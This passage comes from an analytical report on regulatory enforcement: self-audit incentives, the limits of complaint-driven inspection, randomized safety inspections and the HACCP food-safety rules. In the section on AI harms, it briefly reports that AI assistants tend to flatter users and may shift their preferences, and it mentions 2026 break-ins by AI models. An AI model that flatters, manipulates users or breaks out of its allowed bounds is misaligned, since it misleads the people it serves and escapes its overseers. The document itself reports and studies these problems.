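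The case of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is harder to interpret. In a court filing unsealed in November 2025, American school districts alleged that Meta had called off a 2020 research project, known as Project Mercury, after the unwelcome finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Both accounts come from parties to the lawsuit, not from a court.

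In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, one day after a jury verdict in New Mexico on harm to young users (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Meta has appealed (BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August, the New Mexico court ordered the company to pay $567 million and make changes for five years, including limits on teenagers' use (The Irish Times' *Meta ordered to pay $567 million over harm to children’s wellbeing*, 2026).

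These outcomes do not prove that Meta buried its research, or that it would have done better in court without any. A company lawyer might still conclude that internal studies of harm are dangerous to have. But Meta is accused of finding a harm and failing to act on it, whereas the firm in the example fixes what it finds and pays more anyway. The accounting study is closer to the example, because its companies had at least admitted a problem.

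### Secret audits and reduced penalties

Lawmakers have tried two main ways to make it safer for a firm to look for harms. One is an audit privilege, which keeps the findings of a firm's self-audit out of court. By 2000, 21 American states had adopted some form of it for environmental audits, and some also gave firms immunity for harms they discovered and corrected.

The other is a reduced penalty for firms that report themselves. Under the audit policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in December 1995, a firm that finds a violation through a systematic audit can avoid all of the part of the fine that reflects the violation's gravity. It must disclose the violation within 10 days, correct it within 60, take steps to prevent another and cooperate with the agency. A firm that meets the other conditions but finds the violation less systematically gets 75% off that part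 of the fine. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that cause, or may cause, serious harm. The EPA later extended the disclosure deadline to 21 days, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*. The National Law Review describes an online portal that settles some disclosures automatically, with no civil penalty.

The table shows the example under both remedies in their most generous form. The fourth row shows a different approach, a penalty of 20 times the harm for a firm that did not search and 1.25 times the harm for one that did.

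| Rule | Firm does not look | Firm searches and fixes | Firm searches but leaves the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.5 | 3.9 | 9 |
| Privilege: nobody can use the search records | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.5 |
| No penalty for a hazard the firm reports and fixes | 0.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Higher penalty for firms that did not search | 10 | 4.5 | 11 |
| *Cost to society* | *10* | *4.5* | *11* |

Neither privilege nor forgiveness persuades this firm to look, because ignorance still costs it only 0.5, and even a firm that pays no penalty has to pay for the search and the repair. If harm were easier to notice, either could be enough. With privilege, the firm would search if complaints exposed the hazard more than 21% of the time, and with full forgiveness, more than 15%. But at the original 5% chance of exposure, privilege means that a firm that did find the hazard would save a little by leaving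 it alone, since nobody could use the records to show that it knew.

Privilege also hides the findings from the people harmed. If a hiring vendor could keep its selection ratios out of court, a rejected applicant would lose evidence they couldn't get elsewhere. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) concluded that the state privileges did not give companies adequate reasons to monitor, investigate and report wrongdoing. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* reports that environmental groups argue many of the protections amount to a free pass for polluters.

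Leniency for firms that report themselves looks better in the table, but firms choose which violations to disclose. Stafford (2007), in *Should you turn yourself in?*, found that hazardous-waste facilities that reported themselves under the EPA's policy faced less enforcement afterwards. Pfaff and Sanchirico had already pointed out that a firm could exploit such leniency by disclosing minor violations to keep inspectors away from serious ones. They then compared, in a 2004 study, the cases disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with violations that regulators had detected themselves. Stafford reports that over 90% of the disclosed violations in that study concerned reporting and record-keeping.

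One would expect that figure if firms were confessing strategically, but it has other possible explanations. The policy excludes violations that may cause serious harm, and some firms may have fixed larger problems without telling anyone. Whatever the reason, the EPA learned mostly about missing paperwork and very little about pollution.

### Making ignorance more expensive

The fourth row of the table follows what Pfaff and Sanchirico call their benchmark solution. The regulator sets each penalty so that the firm's expected payment equals the harm, whether or not the firm has searched. A firm that did not search has a 5% chance of exposure, so its penalty is 20 times the harm, while a firm that searched has an 80% chance and a penalty of 1.25 times the harm. The firm's costs then match society's in every column, so it searches.

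Arlen and Kraakman recommend something similar for corporate crime. They would impose high penalties and reduce them for companies that monitor their staff, investigate and report. A company that did all three would still pay a substantial amount. If it paid nothing, it would not bear the full cost of a harmful line of business and would do too much of it.

The benchmark is hard to apply because a firm may be unable to pay a penalty of 20 times the harm, and the regulator has to know which firms searched. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using clues about whether a firm searched. A regulator could impose a smaller penalty when it discovers a violation through the firm's own audit documents, and a larger one when it finds the violation without them. It could also add a penalty for any harm that the firm would have fixed if it had known. This would reverse the usual approach in American environmental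 criminal law, which punishes a firm more heavily if it knew of the harm and did nothing.

A search duty is more direct, because the regulator can penalise a firm for not searching even if the hazard never comes to light. In the example, the firm saves 3.4 by not looking. If inspectors check one firm in ten, any fine above 34 for not searching removes that advantage. An extra penalty imposed only if someone exposed the hazard would have to exceed 680 to do the same. The calculation also applies to narrower duties, such as the proposed duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms. But it assumes that inspectors can tell a real search from a token one.

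## What do complaints reveal, and what do they miss?

A regulator that fines firms for not looking for harms has to inspect some of them without waiting for a complaint. Many agencies, however, spend most of their time responding to complaints. Weil reported in *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement* (2010) that worker complaints led to about three quarters of the 2008 investigations by the Wage and Hour Division, which enforces the American minimum wage and overtime rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, where a rejected job applicant would probably turn, also relies on complaints to enforce discrimination law, according to Grittner and Johnson (2020).

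Complaints cost an agency little and give the person harmed a way to be heard. Grittner and Johnson point out that workers are more likely than a central agency to know where the hazards and unpaid hours are. The threat of a complaint may also deter an employer from breaking the rules. But these benefits depend on complaints coming from the worst workplaces.

### Complaints about pollution in Texas

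Some of the best evidence in favour of complaints comes from studies of air pollution. In *Environmental citizen complaints*, Colmer, Evans and Shimshack (2023) matched more than 130,000 complaints made to the Texas environmental regulator with investigations and penalties at over 23,000 facilities between 2003 and 2019.

The regulator investigated fewer than 3% of facilities in any given month, but a complaint raised a facility's chance of being investigated over the next two months by nearly 75 percentage points. *Citizen complaints can be a useful early warning system for governments* (2023), the researchers' own summary, reports that investigations prompted by complaints were two to four times as likely to uncover a violation as other investigations. The violations were also more severe on average. If both kinds of investigation cost about the same, the regulator got much more for its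 money by following complaints.

This is a strong result, but it covers only the places people complained about. Imagine 1,000 plants, of which 100 break the law by giving off a foul smell and another 100 by leaking a gas nobody can smell. Neighbours report all the smelly plants, so every visit that follows a complaint finds a violation. Random visits to the other 900 plants find one only 11% of the time. Visits prompted by complaints are nine times as likely to find a violation, yet an agency that relied on complaints alone would miss half the violations. The Texas records don't show how many violations went unreported.

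Colmer and colleagues also found no evidence that the regulator responded differently to complaints according to an area's racial makeup or income. This is reassuring about how complaints are handled, but it doesn't show whether people in different areas are equally likely to complain.

### Who complains and who keeps quiet

In American workplaces, complaints are a poor guide to where the problems are. In studies from 2005 and 2006, Weil and Pyles compared industries' complaint rates with their rates of overtime violations and, according to Weil's report, found no correlation. They later estimated, conservatively, that there were about 130 overtime violations for every complaint, with large differences between industries. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* covers safety law as well as wages and finds that actual conditions explain a relatively small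 part of complaint activity.

Weil suggests that the Wage and Hour Division sort industries by how common violations are and how often workers complain. Where violations and complaints are both common, or both rare, complaints send investigators to the right places. But in some industries workers complain often although violations are relatively rare, and their complaints draw investigators away from industries where violations are common but workers hardly ever complain. Weil therefore recommends a more thorough investigation when a complaint does come from an industry with many violations and few complaints, because it probably represents many complaints that nobody made.

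A newer survey, *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026), measured the gap directly by asking workers in shops and restaurants what had happened to them. It found that 38% had experienced a violation of labour standards. Of those workers, only 26.5% complained to anyone, usually a manager, and 1.4% reported the violation to a state or federal agency. So out of every 1,000 workers, about 380 experienced a violation, 100 complained and five reported it to an agency.

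Weil and colleagues attribute the gap to fear of retaliation. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Occupational Enforcement* (2024) reports that more than 22% of American workers say this fear would stop them from reporting unsafe conditions. Unions appear to help. Weil and colleagues found that union membership was associated with an eightfold increase in complaints to the government, although unionised workplaces may differ in other ways.

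Some workers have more reason than others to fear complaining. Workplaces with large shares of Hispanic workers have higher injury rates but send fewer complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. When counties joined an immigration enforcement programme, complaints from these workplaces fell and injuries rose. If OSHA had relied only on complaints, these workplaces would have seemed to be getting safer.

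Consumer fraud allows a more precise comparison, because a fraudulent company's customer records show who its victims were. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) matched such records from nine cases to complaints about the same companies. There was about one complaint for every 2,900 victims in a case where customers typically lost $40 to $90, and one for every seven in a case where they lost about $2,800 on average.

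Raval then compared areas by postcode. Complaints relative to victims fall by 61% as the share of Black residents rises from 0 to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. These figures account for other differences such as income and education, but they describe areas, not individual victims. Raval doubts that the gap arises because some people don't know where to complain, since it remained when victims had lost thousands of dollars and had every reason to find out. Lower social trust fits the evidence better.

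*Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019), a later study of 7.1 million complaints, seems to contradict this. It found that residents of heavily Black areas complain more per head than residents of other areas when other characteristics are equal. Both findings can be true if heavily Black areas have much more fraud. Suppose fraudsters cheat 100 residents of one town and 10 complain, while in another town of the same size they cheat 300 and 12 complain. An agency that counts complaints would think the towns have similar problems, although the second has three times as many victims. Raval similarly estimates that heavily Black areas have a slightly higher complaint rate than other areas and more than three times as much fraud.

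An agency can correct for some of this. Raval calculates that complaints from areas with a Black majority should count about twice as much as those from a typical area. But the calculation requires a list of victims, and Raval had to assume that the pattern in nine cases holds for fraud in general. The Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer fraud, has proposed a simpler remedy, a pilot programme of visits to areas with *low* complaint rates.

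### When a regulator relies on complaints alone

The New York City Department of Buildings relies almost entirely on complaints to learn which existing small houses are unsafe. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit of the New York City Department of Buildings' Enforcement* (2025), the department received 74,035 complaints about one- and two-family properties in 2022 and 2023, generally through anonymous calls to the city's 311 line, and attempted 71,954 inspections. It checks new construction periodically, but it could not name any way besides complaints to find out whether existing homes meet the building code. The auditors concluded that the department cannot tell whether the districts with the most recorded violations have the worst houses or just the most complaints.

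The New York City Comptroller's *Department of Buildings' Enforcement of Building Codes* (2025) advised the department to reconsider its reliance on complaints. The department disagreed and said it also hears from construction professionals, other city agencies and its own inspectors, who notice problems while on other jobs. It gave no figures for these sources.

The Comptroller was worried about fairness as well as safety. Seven of the ten districts with the highest penalties had household incomes below the city's median, but this is weak evidence of unfairness because one would expect about five by chance. Housing advocates made the more serious allegation that property developers file complaints against homeowners who cannot afford the repairs, hoping to buy them out. The auditors could not determine how often this happens because the callers are anonymous.

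Raval found that fraud victims in minority areas complain too little, and the authorities may overlook them. New York has almost the opposite problem. The caller there need not be a victim, and the concern in the audit is that poorer owners receive too many penalties. The department could inspect a modest random sample of small houses, which would at least show whether complaints lead it to the right districts. Routine visits to every small house would be expensive and intrusive.

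### Inspections that nobody asked for

Unprompted inspections can prevent harm, and the evidence for this is unusually good in workplace safety. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random, so researchers could study the inspections much like a drug in a clinical trial. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not inspected.

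Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the comparison group. The researchers detected no harm to the firms' sales, credit ratings or chances of survival, and no effect on jobs or wages. California already required both groups to have an injury prevention programme, so the difference reflects the inspections rather than that requirement.

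A federal programme produced a similar result. It focused on the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, where injury rates were two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. OSHA assigned some of the inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each of these prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a 9% drop. That implies an average of about 27 serious injuries per workplace over the same period without an inspection.

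Using machine learning, Johnson and colleagues also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if it had inspected the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. They found that it would have done nearly as well by inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries. The second approach is easier because an agency can forecast injuries from past records, but it generally needs an experiment to learn where its visits make the most difference.

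Neither study compares unprompted inspections with ones that follow a complaint, so they show only that an uninvited visit is better than no visit. Weil's report comes closer to a direct comparison. It found that in fast food and hotels, investigations the Wage and Hour Division started itself generally did more to deter violations at *other* businesses than investigations that began with a complaint. Large fast-food chains, for example, responded to investigations of other outlets in the same area.

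This is consistent with the Texas study, because Colmer and colleagues measured what investigators found at the facility they visited, while Weil measured how other employers behaved afterwards. The difference in deterrence may not be permanent. Investigators are supposed to follow the same procedure at the workplace however the case began, and Weil suspects the gap may be due to what the agency does before and after the visit. The agency uses press releases and letters to employers' organisations to publicise the investigations it starts itself. Publicising investigations that began with a complaint in the same way might deter other employers just as well.

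When money is short, complaints may crowd out the investigations an agency starts itself. Between 1998 and 2007, the Wage and Hour Division's investigations of complaints fell by 43%, from 34,439 to 19,631, while those it started itself fell by 59%, from 15,082 to 6,221. Ignoring a complaint is more likely to be noticed than skipping an unprompted inspection, because the person who complained is waiting for a response. According to The Regulatory Review, law professor Daiquiri Steele would reverse the priority and build enforcement around regular compliance checks.

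For discrimination, the closest comparison is between lawsuits and compliance reviews, in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006). In a compliance review, federal officials examine how a government contractor hires and promotes people, whether or not anyone has complained. Over about three decades, reviews had stronger and more lasting effects than lawsuits on the number of women and Black people in management. Kalev and Dobbin's explanation is that a review changes an employer's routines, whereas a lawsuit mainly makes discrimination more expensive. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on safety inspections because employers aren't reviewed or sued at random. Those that are sued may have been less willing to change from the start.

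### From complaints to prevention in equality law

Some governments have concluded that individual complaints alone cannot deal with discrimination. Ontario reached that conclusion about pay discrimination long before Canada's federal government did. Its Pay Equity Act of 1987 required public employers, and private ones with at least ten employees, to compare women's and men's jobs, much as the federal law now does.

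Baker and Fortin (2004), in *Comparable Worth in a Decentralized Labour Market*, found that many smaller firms, which employed most of the workforce, had not complied properly with the law. Larger firms complied much better, but any gain in the pay of women's jobs there was still very modest, so poor compliance explains only part of the law's weak effect. The law compares jobs within a single employer, so it can do little about a pay gap that exists because women work for employers that pay everyone less.

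Sexual harassment law has moved in the same direction more recently. Australia amended its Sex Discrimination Act in 2022 to give employers a "positive duty" to take reasonable and proportionate measures to eliminate harassment as far as possible. Since December 2023, the Australian Human Rights Commission has been able to open an inquiry when it reasonably suspects a breach, even if nobody has complained.

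Employers in Britain have had a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment since October 2024, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 raises the standard to *all* reasonable steps. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can enforce the duty without a complaint. But a worker cannot go to an employment tribunal just because the employer took no precautions. The worker has to win a harassment claim first, and the tribunal can then increase the compensation by up to 25%.

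Both duties are too recent for a study as thorough as Baker and Fortin's, and their effects will be hard to measure. A duty that works may at first increase the number of complaints, because staff who trust the process are more willing to use it. A fall in complaints could mean less harassment or more fear of reporting it. Anonymous surveys are a better measure because they don't depend on people complaining, which is also why the survey of shop and restaurant workers revealed so much more than the government's own files.

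### AI harms that nobody reports

Complaints should work reasonably well for some harms from AI. A person who finds a fake nude image of themselves online knows something is wrong, and so does a customer whose bank's chatbot gives them someone else's account details. Other harms produce no complaints, even when complaining is easy.

Disparities that appear only in aggregate are the clearest example of harms that complaints miss. Imagine that 100 white and 100 Black applicants play a hiring vendor's games, and the model recommends 50 of the white applicants and 35 of the Black applicants. The Black applicants' selection rate is 70% of the white applicants' rate, below the four-fifths threshold. If the model had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants, 15 more would have gone through, but nobody can say which 15 of the 65 it rejected. This may be one reason New York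 City has received hardly any complaints under its hiring-audit law.

In other cases the harm falls on an identifiable person who never connects it to an AI system. In Raval's account of how fraud complaints arise, victims must first realise what happened, and many do not. People who lose money in a pyramid scheme may blame their own lack of ability, unaware that the structure guarantees that almost everyone loses. People who buy a useless herbal remedy may get better anyway and credit the remedy. A rejected applicant can just as easily blame a bad interview or a weak CV. Colorado's new law requires that people be told when software was used in a decision, which lets them suspect the software but not know whether it made a mistake.

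Users of AI assistants know they are dealing with AI but may still miss the harm. Lange cites evidence that assistants trained on human feedback tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Lange also cites research suggesting that a system trained to maximise engagement has an incentive to shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. A user who enjoys the flattery has no reason to complain, and high satisfaction scores may even be a symptom of the problem.

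Complaints come too late to prevent a rare catastrophe. If one model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster and another has a 0.1% chance, the first has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99¹⁰), and the second has about a 99% chance (0.999¹⁰). After ten years without a disaster, a regulator would therefore have very little evidence of which model it was dealing with, even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other. Smaller incidents can give some warning, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in 2026, but only if they resemble the disaster and somebody notices them.

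A developer's employees could report a danger before it harms anyone, but they may fear retaliation as much as shop workers do, even with the whistleblower protections in the EU and California.

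## Did compulsory hazard analysis make food safer?

Food poisoning is another harm that complaints seldom reveal. Shoppers can't see salmonella on a chicken, and people who fall ill days later rarely know which meal made them sick. American laboratories confirm about 40,000 salmonella infections a year, but the true number may be 30 or more times higher, according to Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012). *Serotype Incidence and Salmonellosis* explains that even when officials investigate a confirmed outbreak, they fail to identify the food about half the time.

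In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box caused an outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. More than 600 people fell ill and four children died. The Department of Agriculture responded in part with a 1996 rule that made HACCP compulsory in meat and poultry plants. The method dated from the 1960s, when NASA asked the Pillsbury Company to help it make safe food for astronauts, and Pillsbury's scientists looked for the points in processing and transport where contamination was most likely.

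### Seven steps in a chicken plant

Consumer Federation of America's *The Promise and Problems of HACCP* (2015) lists seven steps. In an imaginary plant that slaughters and chills chickens, they might work like this:

1. The plant lists its hazards. Salmonella lives in the birds' guts and spreads when a machine tears an intestine. A blade can also shed a chip of metal.
2. It looks for the critical control points. For salmonella it picks the chiller, a tank of cold water with disinfectant in it.
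3. It sets limits. Carcasses must leave the chiller at 4°C or colder, and the disinfectant must stay above a certain concentration.
4. It monitors them. A worker measures both every hour.
5. It corrects failures. At 2 p.m. the carcasses measure 7°C, so the plant holds every bird chilled since the 1 p.m. check, finds a broken pump, repairs it and decides which birds it can still sell.
6. It verifies that the system works. A supervisor checks the thermometers and watches the worker take readings. The plant may also test carcasses for bacteria, because a chiller can stay within its limits all day and still not control salmonella if the limits are wrong.
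7. It keeps records of all this, which a government inspector can read.

A hazard that the plant leaves off its list gets no limit and no checks. According to the Consumer Federation of America, some plants deliberately listed fewer hazards and control points soon after the rule took effect, because inspectors could review only what the plan contained. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the department that enforces the rule, then required at least one control point for every hazard. It later clarified that inspectors could see any record relevant to safety.

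FSIS's 1995 draft rule would have made slaughter plants test for salmonella daily, disinfect all carcasses and chill them within set times. Meat companies argued that these requirements contradicted the HACCP philosophy, and FSIS dropped all three. It also decided not to approve plans in advance. Under the final rule, a chicken plant had to consider salmonella as a hazard but did not have to test for it. FSIS does that testing, while slaughter plants test for ordinary *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination.

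### Were 190,000 illnesses avoided?

Williams and Ebel (2012), who worked for FSIS, produced the best-known estimate of the rule's effect. They credited HACCP with preventing about 190,000 salmonella illnesses from chicken. This is better read as an annual figure than as a total for 1996 to 2000, which is how some accounts, including the one in Food Safety News, present it. The NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter, describes it as the number of cases avoided in 2000 compared with 1995, and later Department of Agriculture research also refers to annual illnesses.

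Williams and Ebel estimated the number of cases prevented using a statistical model built from public health records and surveys of slaughter plants, not a direct count. In the model, the proportion of contaminated chicken carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000. If chicken had been causing about 340,000 cases of illness a year, and illness falls in proportion to contamination, that drop would prevent 190,000 cases a year. Contamination fell by only another 13% between 2000 and 2007, and Williams and Ebel found no statistically significant further gain in health.

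That decline was modest, and the rate rose sharply before it fell. *The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009) reproduces the government's test results. The table shows the percentage of samples that tested positive for salmonella.

| Product | Before the rule | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chickens | 20.0 | 9.1 | 16.3 |
| Ground chicken | 44.6 | 13.8 | 32.4 |
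| Ground turkey | 49.9 | 25.7 | 23.2 |
| Pig carcasses | 8.7 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Ground beef | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

FSIS warns against comparing years too closely, because the season, the weather and the location of the plants all affect the results, and the ground chicken figures come from only a few plants. But the rise in salmonella on whole chickens is large, and it happened when every plant already had a HACCP plan, so having a plan wasn't enough to keep salmonella down.

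The rule cost little. The department's economists later estimated that it raised production costs by about 1.1%, or 0.4 cents per pound of poultry. If it prevented a substantial share of the 190,000 illnesses, it was worth the cost.

### Hazard analysis or the salmonella standard?

HACCP was only one part of the 1996 rule. The USDA summary lists three others: written cleaning procedures, the *E. coli* tests, and a performance standard for salmonella. Under that standard, no more than 12 of 51 chicken carcasses could test positive.

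Large plants started HACCP first, while small plants had until January 1999 to adopt it and very small ones until January 2000. The Federal Register (1996) shows that the salmonella standard applied to each plant from the same date as HACCP. Comparing early and late starters could therefore show the combined effect of HACCP and the standard, but not the separate effect of each.

Ollinger and Moore used data on about 340 plants, almost all of it from 2000, to find which factors were associated with a low rate of positive salmonella tests. They divided the factors into two groups. One, which they called process regulation, was compliance with the compulsory HACCP and cleaning tasks. The other was managers' own decisions, such as buying better equipment, changing the plant's layout or signing a contract with a customer that demanded safer meat. They then estimated how much salmonella would fall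 if every factor improved by 20%.

For a ground beef plant, a 20% improvement in process regulation was associated with a 9.1% reduction in positive tests. If the plant had also taken two of the voluntary measures, those accounted for a further 16.9%, so process regulation explained 35% of the combined 26% reduction. Averaged over all the plants, process regulation explained about one third of the reduction and managers' own actions about two thirds.

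Ollinger and Moore measured whether plants that carried out their compulsory tasks more faithfully had less salmonella than sloppier plants. They could not compare plants with HACCP and plants without it, since all of them had it. They also did not separately study the salmonella standard, which was part of the same rule, and managers may have bought the equipment because they were afraid of failing it. The results therefore do not prove that the government deserves a third of the credit and the market the rest.

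The calculation is also rather fragile. It includes some estimates that were not statistically significant and leaves out those that pointed in an unexpected direction. For cattle, it implies that improving every factor by 20% would cut salmonella by 427%, which is impossible. Ollinger and Moore treat the figures as a guide to the factors' relative importance and warn that their sample does not represent the whole industry. Still, the split suggests that plants which did only the compulsory tasks benefited less from HACCP than plants with another reason to care about food safety. Nearly half of the reduction from managers' own actions came from contracts with buyers or suppliers.

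Chicken parts offer better evidence about the standard. The rule required a hazard analysis for legs, wings and breasts just as it did for whole birds, but for almost two decades only whole birds had a salmonella standard. When FSIS reviewed poultry plants in 2014, 73% were testing carcasses for salmonella and only 4% were testing parts. FSIS's own tests in 2012 had found salmonella on 24% of parts. Some managers may have thought testing the carcass was enough, but the difference is so large that the standard probably led many plants to test when the hazard analysis had not.

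In 2016 FSIS introduced a salmonella standard for chicken parts, which it expected to bring a 30% reduction (Williams, Ebel and colleagues, 2021, *Assessing the effectiveness of performance standards for Salmonella contamination of chicken parts*). The government's scientific advisers, NACMCF (2023), report that salmonella on parts fell by 75% between 2012 and 2020, though part of that fall may have come before the standard. A standard of this kind also needs a test that gives comparable results for every plant, and AI has no equivalent test.

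### The court case that weakened the standard

Originally, if a plant failed to meet the standard in three rounds of tests in a row, FSIS would withdraw its inspectors, and a plant cannot ship meat across state lines without inspection. FSIS hardly ever had to do this. Of roughly 2,050 plants tested by the end of 1999, about 100 failed the first round and 22 failed the second, and 19 of those 22 passed the third.

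Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas beef-grinding company, failed all three rounds of testing. In one round, 47% of its samples were positive, when the standard for ground beef was 7.5%. FSIS moved to suspend inspection, and the company sued.

In December 2001 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Supreme Beef. The law allowed the department to act against insanitary conditions in a plant. But the salmonella was already in the meat when it arrived from the slaughterhouse, according to CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001), so a failed test did not show that the company's plant was dirty. The department replied that grinding spreads salmonella from contaminated meat to clean meat, but the court answered that the standard did not measure this spread because nobody tested the meat when it arrived.

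FSIS kept testing, but a failed test now led mainly to more work for its own staff, who would review the plant's safety system, let the plant revise its plan, and test again. If the plant failed again, FSIS carried out a longer review, but the plant could keep failing tests and selling meat indefinitely.

The ruling doesn't explain the rise in salmonella on chicken very well, because positive tests had already risen from 9.1% to 11.9% in 2001, and the appeals court ruled only in December of that year. Salmonella kept falling in ground beef, the product at issue in the case. Beef companies had another reason to be careful, because since 1994 the department had banned the sale of ground beef containing the *E. coli* strain from the Jack in the Box outbreak. But it was legal to sell raw chicken with salmonella on it, and it remained so for years afterwards.

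The chicken standard was also undemanding. FSIS set it so that a plant with the industry's average contamination would pass 80% of the time. The agency would tighten the standard only if the industry improved, so a plant that did better than required made a stricter standard for itself more likely.

### Publishing the names of the worst plants

FSIS could not close plants for failing, so it turned to publicity. In 2003 it raised the possibility of publishing each plant's results, and in 2004 it announced closer supervision of plants that failed. In February 2006 it sorted plants into three categories, with the top one for plants that had no more than half the permitted number of positive tests. It warned chicken companies that it would favour publication unless 90% of plants reached the top category. Fewer than 90% did, and in March 2008 it began to publish the names of chicken plants in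 the lower two.

Ollinger and Bovay, in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*, followed 185 chicken plants from 2000 to 2010. In the average plant, about 12% of samples were positive until 2006, and between 5% and 7% were positive from 2007 to 2010.

Much of the improvement came before FSIS had named any plants. FSIS's *Poultry Slaughter Tech Report* shows that the proportion of plants in the top category rose from 45% to 73% between the 2006 and 2007 financial years. After adjusting for other influences, Ollinger and Bovay estimate that the share of tests that were positive fell by 6 to 10 percentage points after the 2006 warning and by another 3 to 5 after publication began. Together, these estimates exceed the actual fall because Ollinger and Bovay assume that salmonella would otherwise have kept rising. If it would have levelled off anyway, the effect was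 smaller.

The worst plants behaved differently. Their results improved after FSIS threatened closer supervision in 2004, and again after the 2006 warning, but publication itself had no detectable effect on them. Ollinger and Bovay suggest that these plants sold to customers who cared little about safety. Being named on a list loses a plant business only if its buyers care, so these plants may have found it cheaper to put up with the inspectors than to improve.

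The study has no proper comparison group, because FSIS inspects nearly every chicken plant in the country. The closest substitutes are pig and ground beef plants, which got the new categories and closer supervision but not the specific threat of publication. Their results showed no effect. This supports the idea that publicity made the difference, but salmonella in those industries had been following a separate trend, and Ollinger and Bovay treat the comparison as only suggestive.

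Publication also helped FSIS tighten its lenient standard. *Public Disclosure of Tests for Salmonella* (Ollinger, Wilkus and colleagues, 2017) reports that positive tests fell by about 60% between 2006 and 2010. The drop showed what plants could achieve, and in 2011 FSIS cut the permitted number of positive tests from 12 in 51 to 5 in 51.

### Cleaner chicken, but not clearly fewer illnesses

In *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry*, Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020) examined more than 650,000 government samples of meat and poultry from 2000 to 2018. They found that salmonella contamination fell overall, though the trend varied between products and periods. They say they cannot identify the causes from the data.

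Whether fewer people fell ill is much less clear. Rates of the main foodborne bacterial diseases dropped by 23% between 1996 and 2001, and officials partly credited HACCP, along with safety measures for eggs, seafood and juice (CIDRAP News' *Foodborne bacterial disease rates dropped 23% from 1996 to 2001, CDC says*). But salmonella infections from all sources rose from about 14 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 18 in 2018, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *12 Charts Explore America's Salmonella Problem* (2021). The government had aimed for 11.4 by 2020. WATTAgNet, a poultry industry publication, describes a study of older patients that found no overall fall in hospital admissions for salmonella after HACCP.

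FSIS has argued that these totals prove little, because a rise in illnesses from another food, such as salad, could hide a fall in illnesses from chicken (WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*). That is a fair point about the national rate, but FSIS concedes in its *Exploratory Salmonella Sampling Report* (2024) that illness from poultry itself has remained steady, even though salmonella on poultry has fallen by half since the standards began.

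One likely reason is that the standard counts positive samples, so a carcass with a few bacteria counts the same as one with thousands. It also counts strains of salmonella that do not make people ill. Plants can therefore improve their results without removing the bacteria that do the most harm. This is also a reason to be cautious about the 190,000 figure, which depends on a model of how contamination leads to illness.

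### The juice rule

Fruit juice provides a second test of compulsory HACCP. In 1996, unpasteurised apple juice from Odwalla infected about 70 people with *E. coli*, and a young child died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most food other than meat, made HACCP compulsory for juice processors in 2001 and phased it in by company size from 2002 to 2004.

Minor and Parrett (2017) found that the rule had reduced illnesses linked to juice. However, outbreaks from juice are rare, so one bad year can change the result substantially. The industry had also begun to change before the rule. Odwalla started pasteurising its apple juice after the outbreak, and from 1998 the FDA required warning labels on untreated juice.

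The juice rule also requires processors to reduce any dangerous bacteria that might be in the juice by a factor of at least 100,000. Pasteurisation can do that, but a plant that sells raw chicken has no step that reliably kills all the dangerous bacteria. The better result for juice may therefore be due more to an effective treatment, and to a rule that in practice requires one, than to the hazard analysis.

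### Two companies that had been warned

Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut butter and peanut paste to other food manufacturers. In 2008 and 2009 its products caused a salmonella outbreak that infected more than 700 people, nine of whom died. FDA inspectors found in the records of its plant in Blakely, Georgia, that the company's own tests had detected salmonella about a dozen times over the previous two years. The company had sold the products anyway, in some cases after a second test came back negative.

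A negative result on a second test of that kind is very weak evidence that a batch is safe, because salmonella is spread unevenly through it. Suppose a sample from a contaminated batch tests positive only one time in five. If a company gets a positive result and tests the batch again, the second test will be negative 80% of the time, even though the batch is just as dangerous.

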